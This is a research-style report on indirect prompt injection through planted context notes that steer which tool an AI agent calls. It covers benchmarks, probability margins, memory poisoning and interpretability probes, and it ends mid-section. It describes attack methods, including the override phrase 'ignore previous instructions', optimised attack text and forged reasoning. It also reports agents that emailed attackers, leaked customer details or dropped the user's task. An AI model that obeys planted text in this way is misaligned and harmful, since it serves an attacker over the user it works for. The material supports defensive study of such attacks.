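# Prompt injection through context notes in agent tool selection: how planted instructions change which tool a model picks, and why models differ

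## What is a planted context note, and how does an agent choose a tool?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, for instance to search a website, read a file or send an email. Before each step, the model reads its context, which consists of the user's request, a description of every available tool, and any documents, messages and earlier results it has received. People other than the user often wrote parts of this context. For example, a line in a shared file may recommend one tool over another, or a product review may contain a request addressed to any software that reads it. The literature has no settled name for short passages like these, which comment on the task or the tools, so this report calls them context notes. A planted note is one that an attacker writes to change what the agent does.

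Planting a note is a form of prompt injection, an attack that slips instructions into the text a model reads. Much of the research on prompt injection concerns obvious harm, such as stolen data or unauthorised payments. A planted note can also have a subtler effect and influence an agent's choice between two tools that could both do the job.

### The agent cycle

The cycle starts when the harness, the software around the model, joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the tool descriptions into one text. A tool description gives the tool's name, what it does, and the arguments it accepts, such as a date or an airport. The model usually has no other information about the tool because it doesn't receive the code behind it.

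The model reads this text and, in many designs, writes out some reasoning first. If a tool seems useful, it emits a tool call. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool call as the structured output through which a model selects a tool and supplies values for its arguments. The harness, not the model, parses and executes the call, then appends the result to the context. The model reads the whole context again before it chooses its next step, and the loop ends when it writes an answer to the user instead of another call. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 78 papers, divides the same loop into six steps. Two of them, fetching background documents from a database and reasoning before the call, are optional.

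Tool selection is the step in this loop where the model picks one tool from the list, or none. In the basic design, no separate component compares the tools. The model generates the tool's name as it does any other text, so any passage in the context can affect the choice.

### A travel agent with two search tools

In this example, an AI travel agent has four tools. One reads documents, one sends email, and two, the fictional RouteSearch and FareSearch, search for flights. The two search tools accept the same arguments and work about equally well. A user asks the agent to check the company travel guide and then find a flight from Lisbon to Oslo on 12 May. The agent first fetches the guide, a shared document that outside suppliers can edit. Its next call has to be a flight search, and the context before that call looks like this, without and with a planted note.

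| Part of the context | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Role of a travel assistant | Same |
| Tool descriptions | Document reader, email, RouteSearch, FareSearch | Same |
| User's request | Check the guide, then find a flight from Lisbon to Oslo on 12 May | Same |
| Result of the first call | The guide: baggage limits, fare classes, booking deadlines | The same guide, plus one sentence that names FareSearch as the tool for flight searches |
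| The model's next output | A call to RouteSearch or FareSearch | A call to FareSearch, if the note works |

The two columns differ by one sentence. The attacker might be a supplier who earns a commission on every FareSearch booking, or someone who wants to collect the queries. The user probably won't notice, because the agent returns flights either way.

### Instructions and data in one text

Nothing forces the model to treat the user's request as an instruction and the guide only as information. Harnesses mark the parts of the context with separators, but the model processes separators and contents as a single sequence, as Wang and colleagues explain, and an untrusted passage can imitate a trusted one. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) describes the whole input as "glued together into a sequence of tokens", which are the words and word fragments a model reads. He coined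 the term prompt injection in 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Database programmers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the data separately. Language models have no such separation, because they operate directly on text and lack a formal way to distinguish instructions from data, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *AgentDojo*. Training can make a model less inclined to obey text it retrieves, though Debenedetti and colleagues judged the techniques of the time not foolproof.

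A strict barrier would also break much legitimate work. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) give the example of a document containing a request to send the completed report to a certain address. That request is a valid command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but only material to report on if the user asked for a summary. The travel guide has the same ambiguity and a worse one, because the company's travel office might have written in good faith that staff should search with FareSearch. Whether a note is an attack depends on who wrote it and what the user authorised, not on its wording.

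Researchers distinguish direct from indirect prompt injection. In direct injection, the user's own message contains the instructions, which are typically meant to override the developer's system prompt. In indirect injection, someone other than the user puts the instructions in content the model reads while it works, such as a webpage, an email or a tool result. The note in the travel guide is an indirect injection. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, includes instructions placed in the tools themselves, so a tool description can also contain an injection. An agent with a memory may store a note and read it again in a later session.

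### From demonstrations to benchmarks

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They planted instructions in content read by Microsoft's Bing Chat, by the code assistant GitHub Copilot, and by their own mock applications with search, email and memory tools. Among other things, they showed that an email could make an assistant forward the attack to the user's contacts, but they did not report how often attacks succeeded. In March 2024, *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) did report success rates. It combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases and ran 30 agents through them. Its main measure was the attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the agent follows the planted instructions. An agent built on GPT-4, with a prompt that has the model alternate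 reasoning and actions, had an ASR of 24%, which rose to 47% when a stock phrase told the model to ignore its previous instructions. InjecAgent gives the model a single poisoned tool result and examines what it does next. AgentDojo, released in June 2024, instead has the agent work out the steps of a task in working simulations of an office workspace, a Slack team, a bank and a travel agency. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, and attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents of the day in less than 25% of cases. AgentDojo is still in use and has grown; *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts it at over 900 pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal.

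### Four outcomes

An attack success rate counts "what the planted text wanted", and that can be four rather different things.

In *tool replacement*, the case shown in the table, the agent calls FareSearch instead of RouteSearch. The user still gets the flights, and nothing else happens.

With an *added call*, the agent searches for flights as asked but also does something the user didn't request, such as emailing the itinerary to a stranger. Zhan and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to see a dentist's reviews on a health app. One of the reviews is an instruction to book an appointment, and the attack succeeds if the agent books it.

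In a *dropped task*, the agent acts on the note and leaves the user's request undone. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes one such trial with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model looked up a calendar, and the result contained the planted instruction. The model then immediately sent an email to the attacker's address instead of doing what the user wanted.

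With *changed arguments*, the agent picks the same tool but gives it different inputs. For example, it calls RouteSearch with the wrong date or with a filter for a single airline. Dong and colleagues tested this with a planted memo claiming that a product offer needed the customer's age, gender, income and occupation. Five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models put at least some of these details into an otherwise proper tool call in 20.8% to 75.0% of sessions. Across all five, this happened in 40 of the 90 sessions where a stated policy restricted the use of the data. The customer profiles were synthetic and the experimenters captured the calls locally, so the figures measure what the models wrote, not actual data leaks.

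Existing classifications divide these attacks differently. Chang and colleagues put attacks that add, remove, replace or reorder actions in one category and attacks that change only arguments or output in another, so replacement and added calls share a label. They record separately whether the attacker intends the user's task to still be completed. *CounterSteer* (2026) ranks "tool hijack" as more severe than "parameter manipulation". It defines a hijack as a call to the attacker's tool that carries the attacker's content, so a FareSearch call with the user's own route and date would not qualify.

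### What the tests count

Judging by the best-known ones, most published tests measure whether the agent makes an added tool call for the attacker. InjecAgent counts an attack as successful when the agent runs the attacker's tool, which is harmful and different from the one the user needed. AgentDojo gives the attacker a separate goal and checks the simulated accounts afterwards to see whether the email went out or the money moved. Even in its travel suite, where one user wants the cheapest top-rated hotel in London, the attacker's example goal is to make a separate booking at the most expensive hotel in Paris.

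Such tests answer a practical question, but their results depend on the model's reaction to harm and its competence as well as on how it selects tools. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing out an authentication code, but a model that resists such a goal may still be easy to steer between two harmless tools. Weak models often failed to complete the attacker's goal even when the injection had worked, which made them look safer than they were. Tool replacement largely avoids both problems. Both search tools appear harmless to call, and neither is harder to call than the other, so a shift from RouteSearch to FareSearch comes close to showing only the note's effect on the choice.

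Measuring tool choice requires a comparison with runs that lack the note, which the other outcomes mostly don't need. An agent almost never emails an itinerary to a stranger unprompted, but it may well pick FareSearch without the note. If it does so in 50 of 100 runs without the note and in 90 of 100 with it, the note accounts for only 40 of those 90 runs. The raw attack success rate (ASR) of 90% is then more than double the note's actual effect of 40 percentage points.

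ASR also depends on which runs are counted. Zhan and colleagues report it over valid outputs only, leaving out runs in which the model garbled its format. A less obvious problem is that some agents never read the note. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Haiku, a small Claude model from Anthropic, made no tool calls in any of four trials that involved deleting data. It declined the deletion, cited missing permissions or recommended manual steps, so it could not have seen an instruction planted in a tool result. In a different scenario, it ran an audit tool, received an instruction to change someone's permissions, and reported that no action was required. Both count as failed attacks, but only the audit is evidence of resistance to planted text. Conditional ASR avoids this problem by counting only the trials in which the agent read the note.

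An experiment by Chang and colleagues shows how much the choice of outcome can matter. GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent low-cost OpenAI model, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% on 40 attack cases sampled from AgentDojo's office suite. The researchers then had another model rewrite each case so that the attack stayed on the user's topic, depended on a stated condition, and changed only arguments or answers. The ASR rose to 17.5%, or 7 of 40 cases. Because three properties changed at once and the sample is small, the rise cannot be attributed to changed arguments alone. The result is still a reason to be wary of treating an ASR of 0% on the standard cases as immunity.

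### Planted instructions on the public web

In April 2026 Google published a survey of prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion webpages. Its threat intelligence staff searched the pages for well-known injection phrases, had the Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and reviewed the remainder by hand. Most of the matches were articles about prompt injection. The rest were pranks that change an assistant's tone, guidance from site owners on how to summarise their pages, attempts to keep AI crawlers away, promotion of one business over others, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Google found little sophistication in any of them. Repeated scans showed the malicious category growing by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not give the underlying counts.

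*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang et al., 2026), an independent study, examined 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Injections found through two internet-scanning services brought the total to 15,387. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser never displays, such as comments and metadata. The injections most like the travel guide's note are the 1,040 that promote some content or product, which were found on only 35 hosts. The researchers also gave injected pages to 13 models and asked for a summary. Compliance with the injections peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. However, these models had no tools to choose between.

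Both surveys also started from a list of telltale phrases, most of them variants of "ignore previous instructions". That helps explain why Khodayari and colleagues found an attempt to override the model's task in 99% of their cases. Both surveys would probably have missed a sentence that only recommends FareSearch for flight searches, since it doesn't override anything, so neither survey shows how common such notes are.

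## How can one sentence in the context change which tool is chosen?

Before the travel agent calls a flight search, the model has assigned a probability to each tool it could call. A planted note works by changing those probabilities. This helps explain why the same sentence can change which tool is chosen in one case but not in another, and why a note can shift the probabilities without changing what the agent does.

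### Tool choice as a probability

The notation p(a | context) means the probability that the model takes action a, such as calling FareSearch, given everything it has read. *MemMorph* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes tool selection as the probability of each tool given the agent's current situation and the memory records it has retrieved. A planted note changes p(a | context) to p(a | context + note) without changing the list of tools.

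A language model computes a score for every token it could produce next. A function called the softmax converts these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. A tool's name usually takes several tokens, so the name's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The example below simplifies this by giving each tool a single score. The numbers are illustrative, not measured from any model.

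| Situation | RouteSearch score | FareSearch score | RouteSearch probability | FareSearch probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 4.0 | 2.5 | 82% | 18% |
| A note adds 1.0 to FareSearch | 4.0 | 3.5 | 62% | 38% |
| A note adds 2.0 to FareSearch | 4.0 | 4.5 | 38% | 62% |
| Wider starting gap, no note | 4.0 | 0.0 | 98% | 2% |
| Wider starting gap, a note adds 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 12% |

Only the gap between the tools' scores affects the choice. The decision margin is how far the model's preferred action leads the attacker's target action before the note is added. It is 1.5 in the top row and 4.0 in the fourth. With two tools, the probability of FareSearch is 1 / (1 + e^(margin − push)), where the push is what the note adds to FareSearch's score relative to RouteSearch's. FareSearch becomes the more likely choice once the push exceeds the margin. A push of 2.0 is therefore enough in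 the third row but not in the last, even though the same sentence could produce it in both.

The measured effect of a note also depends on how the software picks a token from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 0, a common setting in experiments, it always takes the most probable token. A note worth 1.0 then appears to do nothing, because the model chooses RouteSearch in every run with or without it. If the software samples from the probabilities instead, the same note raises FareSearch from about 18 runs in 100 to 38. Percentage points can also mislead, because a push of 2.0 raises FareSearch by 44 points from the narrow margin but by only 10 from the wide one.

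A note can also lower the score of the tool the model would otherwise choose, for instance by claiming that RouteSearch is out of date. If the model reasons before acting, the note can change that reasoning, which then becomes part of the context for the tool call.

### Margins and pushes in real models

Models often favour particular tools before they see which ones are available. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which researchers removed the tool list, asked each model ten times which tool it would use for a query, and measured the share of answers that named the most frequent choice. Over 300 queries, that share averaged from 0.61 for Mistral-7B to 0.78 for Qwen-27B, with four other models in between. This suggests that a model seldom starts out indifferent between two tools, though the share isn't a decision margin,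 because it doesn't measure how close the runner-up was or what the model chooses once it sees the real list.

Measuring the size of a push is harder because it requires access to the model's probabilities. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured it for four open-weight models, using 450 written or adapted tasks with one correct next action. The request and the tools stayed fixed, and a single statement in favour of a different action was added. For example, in a task where the agent should exchange an item, the statement named cancelling the order as the right action. A statement marked as coming from an untrusted outside source lowered the correct answer's log-odds (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of everything else, summed over its tokens) by 1.10 on average, and one marked as trusted lowered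 them by 2.08. These figures compare the correct answer with all alternatives, not with one rival tool, so their similarity to the two pushes in the table is a coincidence.

Pushes of that size changed few answers. Across five models, the error rate was 6.7% without the added statement, 9.5% with the untrusted one and 12.2% with the trusted one. Wide margins would explain this. The tasks were built so that trusted evidence always pointed to a single answer, and the prompts included a rule about which sources could settle the question. When Liao and colleagues removed that rule, errors with the untrusted statement rose to 14.9%. Results also varied a good deal between models. With the untrusted statement, DeepSeek-V2-Lite's error rate rose from 20.5% to 28.1%, while Qwen3-4B's fell slightly, from 3.6% to 3.0%. The averages combine errors in tool names and argument values, since each task contributed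 one tool and two arguments.

A margin can hide the influence of a stale record while better evidence is present. In one of the researchers' cases, an airline passenger has authorised two bags, but an old stored preference is for four. Qwen3-4B correctly answers two. It answers four when the authorisation is deleted, and two again when the old preference is deleted as well. This full pattern appeared in only 2.4% of the comparisons in which the researchers removed one piece of valid evidence, but testing only the complete prompt would have missed every instance.

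### Jev, a model that only chooses

The most direct test of the probability account uses Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that doesn't generate text. Jev receives a description of a situation and a fixed list of options, then returns one option and a probability for every option on the list. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) used it to separate shifts in probability from changes of choice, which attack success rates don't distinguish.

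The test used the 510 InjecAgent cases in which the attacker's goal does direct harm, made by combining 17 user requests with 30 such goals. Each case was rebuilt as a single decision, taken just after the planted text arrives in a tool result. Jev could finish with an answer, call the user's tool again, or call the attacker's tool. Within each case, only the text in the attacker's slot of the latest tool result changed, while the request, the record of earlier actions and the options stayed the same. With harmless text in that slot, Jev made a safe choice in all 510 cases.

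InjecAgent's original attack text raised the probability of the attacker's tool by 0.043 on average, but Jev chose that tool in only 9 cases (1.8%). In a version with eight options, the probability rose by a similar amount, 0.038, and Jev chose the tool in 8 cases.

Override phrases weakened the attack on Jev. When InjecAgent's stock phrase preceded the same request, the average gain dropped to 0.009 and Jev never chose the attacker's tool. Wu and Lim then tested the parts of the phrase separately, with five calls per case. Compared with the plain request, telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions lowered the probability of the attacker's tool by 0.032, and an urgency marker lowered it by 0.006. In InjecAgent, the stock phrase roughly doubled the attack success rate for the GPT-4 agent. The Jev experiments do not establish why the effect reversed.

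Introducing the planted request as directly related material, rather than neutrally, raised the probability that the model chose the attacker's tool by only 0.003. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference below 0.02 would be too small to matter. The effect was consistent, with an increase for 25 of the 30 attacker goals.

In the last experiment, the attacker could see Jev's probabilities. A simple search program started from the original text and tried 24 variants per case from a fixed set of 72, keeping a variant only if it raised the target's probability by at least 0.01. The best probability found for each case rose on average from 0.043 to 0.084, mostly in the first eight tries. Wu and Lim then tested the winning texts with five new calls each and counted a success when at least three went to the attacker. Successes rose from 9 cases (1.8%) to 18 (3.5%). The 95% interval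 for the final figure is wide, from 0% to 10%, because the successes came from very few goals and contexts. The new calls were a sensible precaution, since one case succeeded in all five after 16 tries but in only two after 24.

Doubling a tool's small probability rarely makes it the most probable choice, as the margin account would predict. To examine this directly, the researchers sorted the cases by Jev's initial margin, which is the probability of a safe choice minus that of the attacker's tool.

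| Initial margin | Planted text inside a longer tool result | Tool result made up mostly of planted text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 12 of 12 succeeded | 1 of 1 succeeded |
| More than 0.1 | 1 of 468 succeeded | 4 of 29 succeeded |

This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Wu and Lim measured the margin with the original attack already in place, not on the clean context, so it isn't the decision margin defined above. In at least eight of the 13 small-margin cases, the attack had already succeeded before the search began, so the margin mostly reflects that earlier success rather than predicting a new one. All 13 successes in the left column also involve the same attacker goal, an emergency dispatch. The five successes in the right column share a single user context, in which the attacker's text made up between 85% and 91% of the tool result. Rewriting the text in that context could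 raise the target's probability by as much as 0.38, enough to overcome a fairly wide margin. The researchers present the analysis as exploratory, which seems right.

### What may not carry over to language models

A language model can reason in writing about a planted note before it calls a tool. It may persuade itself to follow the suggestion or notice that the request came from a tool result, and what it writes then influences the call. Jev writes no text, so it has no such step, and it isn't obvious whether that makes it easier or harder to steer. Given the reversed effect of the override phrase, findings about wording from one kind of model should not be assumed to hold for the other. Wu and Lim tested one version of one proprietary model, did not test a language model for comparison, and make no claim about which kind is safer.

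The 1.8% success rate is also a poor guide to tool replacement because the attackers' tools in these cases did nothing for the user, so the safe option usually began far ahead. RouteSearch and FareSearch would begin much closer together, and a rise of 0.043 matters more when two options stand at 0.51 and 0.49. The distinction between changing an option's probability and changing the choice should also apply to language models, since they too choose from a distribution, even if most of their users see only the outcome.

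### Notes that name a tool

The cleanest experiment for the travel example would keep the request and tools fixed, add one note naming a tool, and compare several language models. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a close version of this experiment in *From Storage to Steering*, using notes in an agent's long-term memory. They took 36 tools from each of two popular toolkits for building agents, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and gave every tool a safe and a risky version. GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash received ordinary requests under three conditions: with no added memory, with a harmless memory, and with a stored preference for the risky version.

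Without the planted preference, no model chose the risky tool in any trial. Adding the preference as one stored sentence raised the rate to between 97.2% (35 of 36 trials) and 100% for every combination of model and toolkit. The safe tool must have had a considerable advantage before the sentence was added, because the system prompt favoured it and the risky tool was labelled harmful in its own description.

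The note remained effective after Xu and colleagues removed the most obvious cause, a system prompt instruction to put stored preferences ahead of the agent's default guidelines. In this test, run only on LangChain, the rate fell no lower than 94.4% for GPT-5 mini and Claude and stayed at 100% for Gemini. The note still had the authority of something the user had said. An assistant should respect a user's real preference for a tool, so the experiment largely measures whether a model can tell a false preference from a true one when nothing in the text distinguishes them. A stranger's remark in a travel guide has less authority and may well have less effect. The three models' rates are also too close to 100% to show which model is most easily steered.

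In tests by Liao and colleagues, adding a statement in favour of a rival action, marked as untrusted, raised errors by under three percentage points. Like Xu and colleagues, they held the request and the tools fixed. But Liao and colleagues surrounded the statement with trusted evidence for the right answer and a rule about which sources count, while Xu and colleagues presented theirs as the user's own wish. The effect of a statement seems to depend heavily on whom the model treats as its source. Neither experiment tested a choice between two equally suitable tools, where the weakest influence should be enough to change the result.

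A note can change which tool an agent picks without ordering a particular call. In MemMorph, Zhang and colleagues planted three memory records written as a technical fact, an incident report and an operating policy. In one scenario, an agent can either inspect a server's logs or shut the server down at once, and the records make the shutdown look sensible. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, picked the risky tool in 50.5% to 85.9% of tasks, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The main comparison is with other attacks and has no clean-memory condition, so it is unclear how much of that rate the records caused. Mixing record types seems to have made the attack more effective. When all three records were of one type, the success rate in one set-up fell from 78.6% to 59.4%, although part of the drop came from the agent retrieving the records less often.

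### Notes an agent ought to follow

Legitimate notes also change which tool an agent chooses, so it can't ignore all notes. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested notes that a careful developer might add. They used all 544 scenarios of ToolPrivBench, an existing benchmark in which each task comes with three standard tools and three more powerful ones, any of which can do the job. For instance, an agent can change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system, or bypass that system's checks by writing directly to the database. The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error, which can lead the agent to choose a more powerful tool than it needs.

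Eight models ran every scenario under five conditions. The first had no note. In the second, each tool description ended with the tool's privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10, which the system prompt explained in one sentence. In the third, the system prompt told the model to prefer the least powerful tool that would do. The fourth combined the second and third. The fifth was a control that gave each tool's typical response time in the same format. The table shows how often a model called a powerful tool before it had tried all the standard ones.

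| Model | No note | Privilege information | Instruction | Both | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 16.2% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 21.3% | 6.8% | 64.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 42.5% |
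| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 3.5% |

Privilege information, which describes the model's options but contains no command, lowered the rate significantly on every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had almost no room to improve. The instruction lowered the rate much more than the information did on the Qwen models, and about as much on DeepSeek, Kimi and GPT-5.2. Llama's improvement is partly misleading. With the information added, the share of tasks it completed fell from 82.0% to 45.2%, often because it called tools that didn't exist.

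Much of the privilege information's effect was to delay the use of powerful tools. In one scenario about publishing an article, Qwen3.5-397B without a note tried one standard tool, got the error and switched to a powerful one. With the privilege information, it tried all three standard tools before calling the same powerful one. With both the information and the instruction, it retried the first standard tool, which worked. Over all scenarios, the model finished the task without any powerful tool in 18.8% of runs with no note, 21.5% with the information, 39.5% with the instruction and 51.1% with both. An agent that ignored every note would lose all of this improvement.

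Even the control note about response times significantly raised the rate of premature escalation on two models, by 5.7 points on Qwen3-8B and by 12.1 on DeepSeek. On DeepSeek, it also cut the share of runs that ended without any tool call from 32.7% to 12.3%, so part of the increase comes from the model acting more often. Parkinson and colleagues treat this note as neutral because response time has nothing to do with privilege. But response time is an ordinary reason to prefer one tool to another, so the note may not have been neutral about the choice.

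Anyone who can write a false label can influence the model's choice in the same way. On a subset of 100 scenarios, the researchers replaced 30% of the privilege costs with random numbers. The notes still reduced premature escalation by 15 points on Qwen3-8B and 11 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 13 and 16 with correct costs. These differences are well within the noise for a sample that size. Labels therefore need not be perfect to be useful. But Parkinson and colleagues also conclude that a model can follow a wrong label, and that labels therefore have to come from a source that the text the agent reads cannot alter.

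## What happens inside the model when a note changes the choice?

A model computes the scores behind a tool choice through a long internal calculation. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, researchers can record that calculation and change it partway through. They have looked for signs of which tool the model is about to call and who it treats as the author of the text it is reading. A planted note that works as a command presumably has to affect both.

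### How researchers read and edit a model's state

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, has 28. For every token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its result to that list. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final token into a score for each possible next token. Below, a "state" means the residual stream at one token after one layer.

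A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal state. If a probe works, the state contains information about the property, but the model may not use that information. Activation patching tests whether it does. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy a state from one run (the donor) into the other (the recipient), and check whether the recipient's output changes. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the state, so it doesn't require a donor run.

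### Tool vectors

In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) represented each tool as a vector. They gave a model two or three example requests that call for the tool, recorded the model's internal state at the last token of each prompt, and averaged these states. To predict which tool a new request needs, they found the tool vector closest to that request's state. In a demonstration on Google's Gemma 3 4B, this prediction was correct for 29 of 30 new requests.

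The difference between two tool vectors gives a direction from one tool to the other. Wu and colleagues added this direction to the state once, just before the model began its answer:

new state = old state + α × (target tool's vector − original tool's vector)

The factor α, which sets the strength of the edit, was 0.7 in the main test. That test covered eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and all 210 ordered pairs from a list of 15 invented tools. With the edit, the models named the target tool in 56% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model, compared with at most 1% without it. An earlier abstract of *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* gave 93% to 100% for models of this size. The revised paper counts a switch only if the model writes the target's full name. If only the first token has to match, the same models switch in 81% to 100% of pairs.

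An edit at the last layer could work just by raising the score of the tool's name, which would reveal little about how the model chooses. Wu and colleagues therefore also steered three of the models at earlier layers, after removing the part of each direction that acts directly on the tools' names. In the middle layers where steering had its largest advantage over promoting a name, 92% to 100% of the switches still occurred. At the last layer, at most two of the 210 pairs still switched. The model therefore makes part of the choice before it turns its state into a name.

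The results also fit the idea of a decision margin. As the researchers strengthened the edit, the state moved smoothly from one tool vector towards the other, but the call changed abruptly at a single point. Models also made more mistakes when a request's state was about equally close to two tool vectors. On a standard function-calling benchmark, the difference in the state's closeness to its two nearest tool vectors distinguished wrong calls from right ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78 across four models. Here, AUROC is the probability that a random wrong call has a smaller difference than a random right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each model made only 13 to 61 errors, so these estimates are rough.

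Steering never worked between near-synonyms, such as tools for sending email and sending messages, because their vectors are almost parallel, which leaves little difference to steer with. On three models, the success rate also fell as the tool list grew, from 63–75% with 15 tools to 20–25% with 150. In at least 90% of these failures, the model wrote the first word of the target's name and then completed a different tool's name, because an edit at the last layer affects only the first token the model writes.

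RouteSearch and FareSearch are near-synonyms in this sense. The same requests call for both, so their tool vectors would probably be almost identical. A note can still specify one of them by name. The failure is therefore a limit of tool vectors, and isn't evidence that a model's choice between equivalent tools is hard to change.

Models that reason before acting may choose before their visible reasoning begins. Esakkiraja, Rajeswar and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that a linear probe could predict tool-calling decisions with very high confidence from states recorded before generation, in some cases before the model had produced any reasoning. Their steering experiments are evidence that these early states help cause the decisions. If the same is true when a note is planted, the model's written reasoning may partly justify a choice that the note has already settled.

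### Who the model takes to be speaking

Tags in the context mark text with roles such as user and tool. Training is supposed to teach the model to obey text tagged as user and to treat text tagged as tool as data. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models instead infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds. In what they call role confusion, a model can then treat a command on a webpage as a user's instruction because it sounds like one.

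To test this, Ye and colleagues needed a probe that had learned only the effect of the tags. In ordinary conversations, text with a user tag also tends to read like a request, so a probe could learn to detect the tag or the style. They therefore took neutral passages from the web, wrapped each one in five different role tags, and trained a probe to identify the tag from the model's internal state at each token. Because the words were the same under every tag, the probe could rely only on the tag's effect on that state. The probe returns a probability for each role, and they call the probability for the user role Userness and the one for the tool role Toolness.

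They then took 200 real conversations and measured the users' messages twice, once with the correct tags and once with the whole conversation inside tool tags.

| Model | Userness with user tags | Userness with tool tags | Toolness with tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

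The wrong tags lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 points, whereas Userness with tool tags would be close to zero if tags alone determined it. Tags and style evidently affect the same direction in the model's state, and style affects it more. The model might still record the true tag somewhere the probe doesn't measure. The confusion was milder when a command was inside a real webpage. In 100 such attacks on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the planted commands averaged 51% Userness and 33% Toolness.

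Userness also predicted whether an attack would work. Ye and colleagues had an agent built on gpt-oss-20b summarise webpages that hid a command to upload a file of secrets. They surrounded the same command with 212 framings. Some attributed it to the user or to a tool, others imitated the formatting of various chat systems, and 30 gave no hint of a role. They measured Userness on the command's tokens, before the model responded. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

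Ye and colleagues found that Userness still predicted success in a regression that controlled for the role each framing claimed (coefficient 6.01, standard error 1.30). By that estimate, a 10-percentage-point rise in Userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. This partly answers the objection that framings mentioning the user might just be better attacks, whatever they do to the model's state. But the researchers changed Userness only by changing the text, so the same wording could have raised both Userness and success without one causing the other.

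The evidence that style matters is stronger for an attack that imitates the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues took harmful chat requests and added fabricated reasoning in favour of complying. The attack succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% of the time when another model rewrote the same arguments in ordinary prose. On gpt-oss-20b, the rewrite also lowered the probe's estimate of the probability that the text was the model's own reasoning, from 79% to 29%. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), which suggests that the models weren't evaluating the arguments. In the agent test, planted commands with forged reasoning succeeded 56% to 70% of the time. Without it, they succeeded 0% to 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where they succeeded 26% of the time.

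The probes also had some success with ordinary disagreements. In 160 prompts where the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions, the balance between the two role probabilities predicted whether gpt-oss-20b would follow the user, with an AUROC of 0.74. Predicting from the number of tokens gave an AUROC of 0.59.

### Does the role signal control the tool choice?

A signal can predict an attack's success without causing it. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for a role signal and then edited it to see whether the tool choice changed.

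Ye and colleagues use "role" to mean the tag around a passage, whereas Yu and colleagues use it to mean whether the user authorised a command or only supplied it as material. In Yu and colleagues' prompts, a command, such as to work out a small sum, follows either a request to carry it out or a request to summarise a note. Each appears with and without quotation marks, which makes four versions. With 60 commands and six sets of paraphrases, this gave 1,440 prompts per model.

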